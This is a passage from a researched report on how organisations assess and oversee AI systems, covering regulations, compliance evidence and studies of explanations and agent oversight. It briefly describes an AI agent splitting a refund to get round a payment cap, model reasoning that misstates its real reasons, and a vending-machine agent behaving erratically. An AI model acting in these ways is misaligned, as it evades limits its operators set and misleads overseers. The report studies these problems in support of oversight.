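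The retailer may have had a good reason to raise the cap, perhaps because it had started selling laptops. In that case, it could let the agent pay refunds up to $200 and hold the 100 larger ones each month for a clerk to check, about five each working day. If she stops three of the four large errors, the expected loss falls from $14,160 to about $5,160 a month. This assumes she really checks the refunds, which the assessors would also need to test.

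Somebody with the authority to refuse must then accept the remaining $5,160 or ask for further measures. NIST wants executive leadership to take responsibility for such decisions. In practice, the person who signs often cannot stop the tool or has seen only a colour on a chart. The organisation should also set its limit on acceptable loss before it sees the results, because afterwards it is tempting to accept whatever loss the assessors found. NIST does not prescribe a limit, but if the risk is unacceptable, it advises organisations to safely stop using the system until they can manage the risk.

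If managers decide to stop using a system, their reasons are worth recording. The US Department of Veterans Affairs retired a tool that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers, because it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify its cost. GAO found that officials had recorded no lessons from it, although the department had several other AI projects on suicide prevention.

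The last step is to choose the triggers and set the date of the next assessment, based on the expected rate of change and the possible harm. For the refund agent, any change to the cap should be a trigger. Triggers often fail because nobody is responsible for reporting the event. The simplest remedy is to require the assessment owner's approval before anyone can change the setting.

### Why managers and users are both needed

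Managers know what the tool is for, how much the organisation can afford to lose and what the law requires. Users know how it fails from day to day and how they get around the failures. At the retailer, a manager would know that the cap went up because of the laptops. A clerk might know that the agent sometimes pays twice when a customer sends the same request by email and by chat. If they assessed the agent separately, the manager could approve the higher cap without knowing about the double payments, and the clerk might report them without knowing that each could now cost $5,000.

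Both groups also have reasons to give an inaccurate account. A manager who chose the tool may pick a flattering measure to avoid admitting a bad purchase. Users may hide a tool that saves them time if they expect to lose it, or exaggerate the faults of one they dislike or fear will replace them. NIST recommends involving independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, and consulting users where the risk warrants it. A small company could ask a manager from another department to lead the assessment and let users report directly to that person.

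Unapproved AI use at work appears to be common. In a 2025 survey that Microsoft commissioned in the UK, 71% of employees said they had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, and 51% said they did so every week. Microsoft sells AI tools that employers can approve instead. In *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an international survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, more than half of the employees who used AI at work had hidden their use, and nearly half had put company information into public AI tools. KPMG helped pay for the survey and sells advice on managing AI.

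Both sponsors can profit from alarming results, and the answers depend heavily on the question. Someone who once asked a chatbot to reword an email and someone who uploads customer records every day both count as having used an unapproved tool. The surveys are good reason to expect unapproved use, but a particular employer cannot use them to work out how much of it there is or how risky it is.

An employer can learn more about which AI tools its staff use by combining network records with an anonymous survey. Network records miss use on personal phones, and staff will answer the survey honestly only if they don't expect punishment. The employer could promise not to discipline people for uses they disclose before a certain date, and offer an approved tool for the same task where it can. If it bans every tool that staff mention, they will probably mention fewer at the next assessment.

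## What laws and standards require, and whether organisations comply

A manager who skips an assessment saves staff time this month, but the harm the assessment might have prevented may not appear for a year, or may fall on someone else. Organisations therefore have a good reason to make assessments compulsory rather than let whoever runs the tool decide whether to do them.

### Why organisations make assessment compulsory

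Some organisations assess their AI systems because a law or a regulator requires it. Others do so to limit what they will have to pay when a tool goes wrong. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The award was under C$1,000, but a company whose chatbot gives the same wrong answer to thousands of customers could owe much more. A record of regular assessments doesn't remove that liability, though it may help to show that the company took care.

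Customers can also demand evidence. US federal agencies must now determine at the start of a purchase whether it involves high-impact AI, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Vendors that want the contract then have a reason to supply test results. Insurers can likewise make an assessment a condition of cover.

Another motive is to make a named person answer for the risk. When a committee approves a tool, each member can assume that someone else checked the difficult part. A manager who must approve it alone has more reason to ask questions, at least if they can refuse.

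These motives don't all favour the same kind of assessment. A company that mainly fears lawsuits wants tidy records, and it may be reluctant to write down a fault that it doesn't intend to fix. Cost also discourages thorough checking. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer-service agent. The estimate covers one workflow, and MongoDB sells software to companies that build such agents, but the figure shows how much a bank might save by giving its reviewers less time.

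### The main rules compared

The rules below differ in whom they cover. M-25-21 is a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to US federal agencies. The EU's AI Act covers developers and deployers in both the public and private sectors, with the heaviest duties for high-risk systems. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard that any organisation can adopt. Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), wrote its guidelines for financial institutions. New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools that employers use to choose staff.

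| Rule | Who assesses | How often | If the organisation falls short | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | The agency, with an internal reviewer | On a schedule the agency sets, and after significant modification | It must stop using the tool | Applies; deadline was 3 April 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The developer; some deployers also assess effects on people's rights | Regularly, with no fixed interval | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Main duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
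| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation; an outside body if it wants a certificate | At planned intervals and after significant changes | It may lose the certificate | Voluntary |
| MAS guidelines | The financial institution | Regularly, with no fixed interval | It may face closer supervision | Issued; expectations start in October 2027 and October 2028 |
| Local Law 144 | An independent auditor | At least once a year | Civil penalties of up to $1,500 per violation | Enforced since July 2023 |

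Only the New York law, the narrowest of the five, sets a fixed interval. The others let the organisation decide the timing. This is sensible to the extent that tools change at different rates, but an organisation could choose a very long interval and still comply with the wording.

### The US memorandum M-25-21

OMB memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), applies its strictest requirements to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the tool's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, police risk assessments, benefit claims and federal hiring. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories doesn't meet the definition must document the reasons.

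Before deploying an AI tool for a high-impact use, the agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the tool's purpose, expected benefit, data quality, costs, and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. It must also include a schedule for periodic reassessment and a procedure for reassessing the tool after a significant modification.

A significant modification is much the same as the significant change defined earlier. For example, if a benefits office assessed a tool for drafting letters and then began using it to reject claims, the office would have to reassess the tool even if the software had not changed.

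An independent reviewer must look for gaps in the assessment, and the agency must pass any comments to the person who accepts the risk. The reviewer works for the same agency, and the only condition is that they did not help develop the tool. They could therefore report to the manager who wants to use the tool, which makes the review weaker than an audit.

The person who accepts the risk has to sign. OMB wants agencies to give this job to trained officials at the lowest appropriate level, preferably those accountable for what the tool is supposed to achieve. Such an official has a reason to want a favourable result, so the independent reviewer's comments matter most in these cases, but the reviewer is also least likely to be senior enough to insist on them.

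After deployment, the agency must do the following:

- Monitor the tool through testing and periodic human review, where feasible, and look for changes in the system, its data or its use.
- Train operators periodically on the particular tool, so that they can interpret its output and manage its risks.
- Provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe, meaning a mechanism that limits harm automatically without waiting for a person.
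- Give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.

If a high-impact use doesn't comply with these practices, the agency must safely discontinue it. There are two main exceptions. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer has certified it. The officer can also waive a requirement in writing, on the grounds that meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, and must recertify each waiver every year, reassess it if conditions change significantly, and report it to OMB within 30 days of granting it.

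Waivers must be checked every year, but agencies can choose how often to carry out ordinary reassessments. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by an unassessed tool cannot sue an agency for violating the memorandum. Enforcement depends mostly on OMB and the agencies themselves.

### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The AI Act divides the work between developers and deployers. Article 9 requires the developer of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life, with regular review and updating. Under Article 14, the developer must also design the system so that people can oversee it. The Article mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong.

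Article 26 requires deployers to choose competent overseers, follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's summary. A deployer that finds the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights must inform the developer and the authorities and suspend use, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

Fewer deployers have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights under Article 27. The German engineering association VDE lists public institutions, private bodies that provide public services, and banks and insurers that use AI for credit checks or to price life and health insurance. These deployers must complete the assessment before first use and update it when the facts change. A private company that buys a hiring tool is not on this list. It must oversee and monitor the tool, but the AI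 Act leaves most of the formal risk assessment to the developer, who may never see how the company uses it. (Data protection law may require the company to carry out a separate assessment.)

The EU postponed these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to apply. Articles 9, 14, 26 and 27 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas such as recruitment, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The new dates will not move automatically if the standards are late again.

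It is less clear whether the duty to monitor systems after sale already applies. Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform in use, and it sits outside the part of the Act that Legal 500 describes as postponed. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the duty as applying since 2 August 2026 to certain AI systems in regulated products. However, the rules that define which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part, and it is hard to see how the duty could work fully without them. The Omnibus also simplified the duty by no longer requiring developers to follow a Commission template for their monitoring plans, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

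Many older systems, such as hiring tools put on the market before December 2027, will be covered by the EU's high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems for public authorities are treated separately. Under M-25-21, a significant change means that a tool already covered needs another assessment, whereas in the EU it can bring an older tool under the rules for the first time. Developers could therefore have a reason to delay useful redesigns or to describe large changes as small ones.

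National authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). For now, these powers cover matters such as prohibited practices and transparency. When authorities start to check human oversight, many deployers may have little to show. An IAPP article warns that teams often point to an organisational chart as evidence, and recommends that they instead record who reviews the system, what that person may decide, what should prompt intervention and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

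### ISO/IEC 42001, US banks and Singapore

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI across an organisation. It requires risk assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes occur, along with internal audits and reviews by senior managers. An outside body can certify the organisation, usually for three years with yearly checks in between. The certificate covers the management process, not the safety of any particular tool. A company could follow its procedure perfectly and still use a model that makes too many mistakes, provided it had assessed and accepted them. Buyers can still use the certificate to check that a vendor has a process.

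US banks have dealt with a similar problem for longer, since they use statistical models to set credit limits and estimate losses. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance on model risk (SR 11-7 at the Federal Reserve). Under this guidance, banks should review each model at least once a year, and more often if warranted. Models should also face "effective challenge", which means criticism from informed people who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made. M-25-21 also calls for independent reviewers, but says little about whether they should have the influence to get changes made.

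That guidance assumed that a bank could describe a model's purpose fairly narrowly, but an AI agent may use one model to answer a customer, search a database and start a payment. For generative and agentic systems, OCC examiners now have the 2026 framework described earlier.

MAS issued its AI guidelines on 7 October 2026, after a consultation that began in November 2025. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and take effect in phases over two years. By 7 October 2027, institutions should have their governance in place and be able to list their AI tools and assess their risks. They have until October 2028 to meet the expectations on testing, monitoring, human control and skilled staff. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that each institution's inventory should name the people accountable for a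 system and its approved uses. Risk assessments should consider how much autonomy the system has and what would happen if it performed badly.

The controls a financial institution needs depend on the risk. If a bank uses AI only to proofread emails or summarise internal notes, a basic policy is enough, such as a ban on entering client information. A system that decides who gets a loan needs much stricter controls. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* adds that a financial institution remains accountable for AI supplied by others. If it can't bring the risk of a vendor's tool within its limits, it should consider restricting, suspending or replacing the tool.

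These are a supervisor's expectations, not a statute with a fixed fine for each breach. They may still be effective, since a bank has to deal with its supervisor every year. But MAS has not yet decided what additional guidance AI agents need, and intends to consult on it in 2027.

### What US agencies did about the 2026 deadline

The US government provides the best recent evidence on compliance, because its agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses. Agencies had a year to apply the M-25-21 practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. After the deadline passed on 3 April 2026, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done and published their findings in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

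The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which had the most to do, filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four other uses or returned them to a pre-deployment stage. If all four had been in use, the VA withdrew about 4% of its deployed high-impact tools. This is some evidence that the deadline changed the agency's use of AI as well as its paperwork, although the VA may have planned to withdraw the tools anyway.

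Other agencies had far fewer tools to assess and still didn't finish. NASA told the reporters that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete and the monitoring procedures as still in development. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. On a strict reading of M-25-21, an agency should have stopped using a non-compliant tool unless it had a waiver or exemption.

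Some agencies reduced their compliance work by reclassifying AI uses. The Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from its two deployed high-impact uses, so the minimum practices no longer applied. Both were at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and included Microsoft's Copilot products. The change may well have been correct, because a general office assistant is rarely the main basis for a decision about somebody's rights. But unless an agency explains its reasons, readers of the inventory can't tell whether a reclassification at the deadline corrected an error or avoided an assessment.

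The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which has more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages, did not update its inventory until July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes several changes in the entries:

- Customs and Border Protection decided that a mobile identity tool for travellers was not high-impact after all. It gave no reason and deleted the risk information it had previously published.
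- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) relabelled a licence-plate tool as a pilot, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. It also removed the safeguard fields, all of which had read "in-progress".
- A translation tool used in immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, but the public inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.
- ICE retired a tool that had scored people from one to five on how likely they were to evade the authorities. The agency had used it since February 2019.

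The last change may have removed a source of harm, although the inventory doesn't show whether it did or why ICE acted. The first two changes made the inventory less useful to anyone trying to check the tools. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary of their reasons when they decide that a presumed high-impact use doesn't qualify. DHS gave a reason for downgrading another tool, a search function for visa records, so it could evidently have given one for the traveller tool.

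An inventory can also show no high-impact uses because the agency has not looked carefully. The Small Business Administration (SBA) reported none. It did not publish its first public inventory until March 2026, two months late, although a 2022 law required agencies to publish one every year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) criticised the SBA's inconsistent reporting, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. In September, the SBA's inspector general called for better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The SBA's report is therefore weak evidence that it had no high-impact uses, though it may have had none.

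Waivers were rare. The Department of Energy was one of the few agencies with one in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that it did not classify as high-impact. An agency that can reclassify a tool or call it a pilot has little need of a waiver, which its most senior AI official must justify and renew every year. The small number of waivers therefore does not show that agencies found the requirements easy.

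Completed fields are also weak evidence that the people named in them have time for the work. An IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts, as Will reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (2026). If an agency assigns an overseer to every tool and later loses half of its overseers, the assessment can stay the same.

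### When human review removes the duty to assess

One difficulty with the rules on high-impact AI is that human oversight can affect whether a use counts as high-impact. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the federal government, advised agencies that most uses of AI in hiring are not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026), OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, the official's own judgement justifies the decision, and the AI output is generally not its principal basis.

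OPM had reason to object to agencies treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact, including drafting job announcements. Assessing each one would take specialists away from more dangerous tools. OPM also said that human oversight alone does not exempt a tool, because the official overseeing it has to do a real review.

An assessment ought to find out, among other things, whether officials do a real review. Suppose an agency's AI tool summarises 500 applications and recommends 20 candidates. If the official reads only those 20 summaries, the tool has in effect rejected the other 480 people. The agency could still classify the use as not high-impact because its written procedure includes an independent review. It would then have no duty under M-25-21 to train the official or to monitor the tool for adverse effects, even though monitoring might have shown that the review wasn't working.

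Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, made a similar objection to how OPM treats applicant evaluations. He welcomed the clearer instructions but warned that a tool could strongly affect an outcome without counting as high-impact. M-25-21 allows agencies to classify a use as high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. A sensible compromise would be to let an agency base an exemption on human review only after it has tested that review on a sample of cases.

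### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Anyone can look for the summary and notice on an employer's website, so compliance should be easy to measure.

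*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, examined compliance with New York City's Local Law 144 soon after enforcement began. Student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, since some may not have used an automated hiring tool. The law also covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers decide whether theirs qualifies. The study therefore couldn't calculate a compliance rate, but it showed that a member of the public could not tell an exempt employer from one ignoring the law.

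A later audit by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, examined the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department also relied mainly on complaints and received very few, as might be expected when rejected applicants seldom know that software played a part.

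Both the city law and M-25-21 make the duty depend on how much a tool contributes to a human decision, and both let the organisation judge this first. This arrangement is weak unless somebody else checks a sample of the exemptions, because an inspector who looks only at completed audits will miss the employers that wrongly decided they didn't need one.

### Whether inspections reduce harm

None of this evidence shows whether assessments make AI less harmful. The VA's 90 completed entries show only that its staff filled in the required fields, not how many patients a faulty tool would have harmed without the assessments. A simple comparison of assessed and unassessed tools wouldn't show whether assessments work either, because organisations tend to assess the riskier tools, which could do more harm than the others even if the assessments helped.

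Workplace safety researchers got around this problem by studying California, where the safety regulator used to choose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and injury costs fell by 26% more. The study found no sign that inspections led to job losses or put companies out of business.

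Random choice matters here because regulators often inspect a workplace after an accident. Accidents are partly bad luck, so the following year would probably be better even without an inspection. The study also took its injury figures from workers' compensation claims rather than from what employers wrote on an inspection form.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) later found a similar effect in a federal programme that also chose some workplaces at random. On average, each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of about 9%. The benefit of inspections was therefore not limited to California.

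The safety inspection studies apply only loosely to AI. The inspectors came from outside, the employer did not choose them, and they could impose fines. They looked for hazards they knew how to recognise, such as a missing guard on a machine. Most AI assessments under the rules above are internal, and the assessor may not know what a dangerous fault looks like. The studies therefore support outside inspection with penalties more than they support self-assessment.

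An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat is closer to the AI case in one respect, because companies there also normally chose and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan report that, for a randomly selected group of plants, they instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their measurements checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Formal independence had evidently done little to prevent false reports while plants could choose and pay their auditors. New York employers usually hire their own bias auditors, and reviewers under M-25-21 have the same employer as the people whose work they review.

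A government could run a comparable test on AI. Few agencies can send outside reviewers to every high-impact tool at once, so they could choose at random which tools to review first. After a year, they could compare wrong decisions, successful appeals and injuries between the reviewed tools and those still waiting, using records that the tools' managers do not control. Agencies could draw the sample from the existing federal inventories, but they would first have to stop removing tools from them without explanation.

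## Why complex systems are hard for their overseers to understand

How much an overseer needs to understand about a system depends on what she has to decide. A clerk who sees a refund tool send €500 to the wrong customer can stop it knowing only what it did. To correct the fault, somebody has to find out why the tool chose that customer. Before a manager lets the tool run unattended over a weekend, he needs a fair idea of what it will do.

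### From a fixed rule to several agents

| System | What did it do? | Why did it do it? | What will it do next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Paid or refused | The rule gives the reason | Anyone can apply the rule to the next request |
| Risk score | Produced one number | Easy to work out from a short formula, hard with hundreds of inputs | The same inputs give the same number |
| Language model | Wrote a text | The model contains no readable rule | It may answer the same request differently |
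| Agent | Took many steps with several tools | Each step depends on the model and on what earlier steps returned | It also depends on websites, files and replies the agent has yet to meet |
| Several agents | Left several records that somebody has to join up | The cause may lie in what another agent passed on | It also depends on how the agents respond to each other |

If a system follows a fixed rule, such as "pay if the goods came back within 30 days and cost less than €200", an overseer can answer all three questions by reading that one line. A fraud score with hundreds of inputs is harder to explain, but the overseer can still see the whole output at a glance.

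A language model consists of billions of numbers, which training adjusted until the outputs were good enough. It contains no line of code that decides whether to grant a refund. An engineer with full access could print every number and still not find the reason for a refund, and a deployer that bought the tool usually lacks even that access.

An agent also makes it hard to establish what happened. The record may be complete, but somebody has to read it, and steps that look harmless individually can do harm together. If a customer asks for €600 and the refund tool may pay at most €200 at a time, the tool could make three payments. A clerk who approves each payment separately sees three permitted refunds, and would probably notice the problem only if her screen grouped payments by customer.

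When several agents handle a task in sequence, one agent's mistake can be hard to see in the records of the others. Suppose one agent summarises customers' emails, a second decides on refunds and a third pays them. A customer writes that the box was damaged but the laptop works, and the first agent's summary mentions a damaged laptop. The second agent approves a refund, which is reasonable given the summary, and the third pays the approved amount. An overseer has to compare the summary with the original email to find the mistake, and neither of the later agents received that email.

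An agent's past performance is a poor guide to what it will do next. In the vending machine experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, the agent was good at finding out which drinks the staff wanted and where to buy them. But it also sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A manager who had watched it order drinks for a week would have had no reason to expect either behavior.

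### What a model's written reasoning is worth

Many language models can write out their reasoning step by step, but this reasoning is more output from the same model and need not match what drove the decision, even though it reads like an explanation. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) cites earlier research that found such mismatches. For example, a refund tool might refuse a request mainly because of the customer's postcode but write that the receipt was unclear. A clerk who read this would check the receipt and not consider the postcode.

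For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced programmers who work with agents. One said that his agent was wrong about its own reasons roughly 10% of the time but still sounded very confident. That is one person's guess about one tool, but the paper also concludes that written reasoning is inherently unreliable, even though it gives people something to monitor.

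Written reasoning is therefore more useful for detecting problems than for ruling them out. If it includes a plan to get round the refund limit, the overseer has good reason to stop the tool, but she learns much less when nothing looks wrong.

An explanation can also be useful without accurately describing how a system reached its answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that, for a single decision, this accuracy matters less than whether the explanation lets a person verify the answer. For example, a tool might find a contract clause through a process that nobody understands, but if it quotes the clause, the reader can look it up. A fully accurate account of the search could be too long for anyone to check.

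### Whether explanations help people reject wrong answers

An explanation can improve people's decisions by getting them to accept more of the system's right answers or reject more of its wrong ones. Only the second makes them better at catching the system's errors, so higher overall accuracy doesn't show that oversight has improved.

Three recent experiments measured both effects. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared AI advice with and without a written rationale. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from scans and a short description. Some worked alone, and the others received output from GPT-4, an older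 OpenAI model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning.

| Experiment | What people saw | Followed right answers | Overruled or corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Advice only | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| | Advice and explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* | Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
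| | Answer and model-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Diagnosis only | 81–90% | 69–75% |
| | Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 70% |
| | List of five diagnoses | 75–88% | 20–37% |

(The ranges for the radiologists cover cases in which GPT-4's explanation was correct and cases in which it wasn't. For the list, the figures refer to the diagnosis at the top.)

In the first experiment, explanations mainly made people more willing to accept advice. If a system produced 1,000 outputs and 100 were wrong, the experiment's rates imply that people with explanations would accept about 42 more right answers and two more wrong ones than people without explanations. The difference in wrong answers could easily be due to chance. People with explanations would make better decisions overall, but they would not catch more of the system's errors.

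The LSAT result is the best evidence that explanations help. People corrected far more wrong answers when they could read the model's reasons, although they still left more than half uncorrected. An LSAT question contains all the information needed to check the answer, so the result fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they make verification possible. Many of the cases an overseer reviews do not contain that information.

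The radiology results are harder to interpret. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues say the reasoning helped doctors spot errors. It did so in comparison with the list of five, but doctors who saw the reasoning followed wrong answers about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. Part of the gain probably came from GPT-4 being more accurate, since it diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it didn't. The step-by-step group saw wrong answers for only four patients, too few to estimate precisely how often doctors follow them.

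Explanations can also make people accept more wrong answers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only a model's predictions followed the accurate ones more often than the inaccurate ones. Adding explanations increased reliance on inaccurate predictions by at least as much as on accurate ones. The explanations didn't improve average accuracy, and persuasive ones made people take longer to decide.

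In studies of medical images, explanations of an AI's predictions have improved doctors' accuracy slightly or not at all. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% with AI predictions alone to 82.7%, but 20 of them did worse. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. The AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding visual explanations raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant.

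One reason for these disappointing results may be that people read an explanation less critically once they agree with the answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who agreed more with a model's answer detected fewer errors in its reasoning. This is a problem for oversight because overseers most need help finding errors in answers that already look right to them.

The format in which reasoning is shown also affects how well people find errors in it, and people are not good at choosing the format. Lim and colleagues showed 50 people the same problem with reasoning in six formats, and planted an error in some of the versions. With plain numbered steps, people located 95.5% of the errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct versions. They did much worse with the most popular format, which set out a plan before carrying it out, locating 57.1% of the errors and raising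 false alarms on 19.2% of the correct versions. Each percentage comes from fewer than 50 judgements, and the reasoning averaged under four steps, far shorter than many agents' records. Still, a deployer that chooses a format by asking staff which they like could easily choose a bad one.

Showing people the evidence may be more useful than giving them a better argument. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people relied mainly on the evidence behind the AI's verdict, whether or not they also saw an explanation. When the evidence appeared beside the verdict, they engaged with sources much more than people usually do when given links. *Show me the evidence* (2026) cites earlier studies that found few people inspect linked sources.

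### How programmers oversee their agents

In most of these experiments, people judged single answers. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 programmers about whole tasks that agents carried out in real jobs. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, partly because confidentiality agreements made people elsewhere reluctant to talk. The other five described similar experiences. The interviews show what some heavy users do, but not how common it is.

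The programmers described four kinds of oversight. Before giving the agent a task, they set its permissions and wrote standing instructions, such as a list of things it must never delete. They then planned the work with the agent, sometimes writing the crucial piece of code themselves. They could watch the agent as it worked, but rarely did, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. They talked most about the fourth kind, reviewing the finished result.

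Programmers found the code hard to review because they had not written it. One who only wanted to change a font size had to spend quite some time working out how the code set it. When asked to fix a fault, the agent might change other parts of the code too, so the programmers felt they had to review everything again.

They coped by taking four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done, although an agent can depart from its plan.
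- They took passed tests as proof that the code was correct. This is only as good as the tests, and if the agent wrote both from the same misunderstanding, they will agree with each other.
- They skimmed the output, the agent's reasons and its summary of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they lacked the knowledge to judge it. One released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that they "looked legit".

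Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and for some work that seems right. Nobody needs to understand every line of a prototype that will be discarded after a demonstration. One programmer who worked on part of a larger system did read and approve every line, because colleagues would rely on him to know how it worked. The last shortcut is harder to defend, because it means that users scrutinize an agent least effectively in the areas they know least about.

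### Showing people what an agent did

If an agent's record is too long to read, a better display might help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that normally lists its steps with summaries and screenshots.

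In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. Leaving aside runs that hit technical faults or ran out of time, the results were wrong in:

- one of nine attempts to put a particular pizza in an online basket
- five of ten attempts to list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site
- ten of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

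In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of them went on to find the correct answer.

The second study gave people finished tasks and three new displays. They recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The checklist also took the longest, about nine minutes per wrong answer compared with seven for the flowchart. Each display came with different tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and a flowchart makes a process look reasonable without showing how well the agent carried out each step.

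The third study compared the usual record with a display that linked the checklist to the individual steps. Each person judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Usual record | New display |
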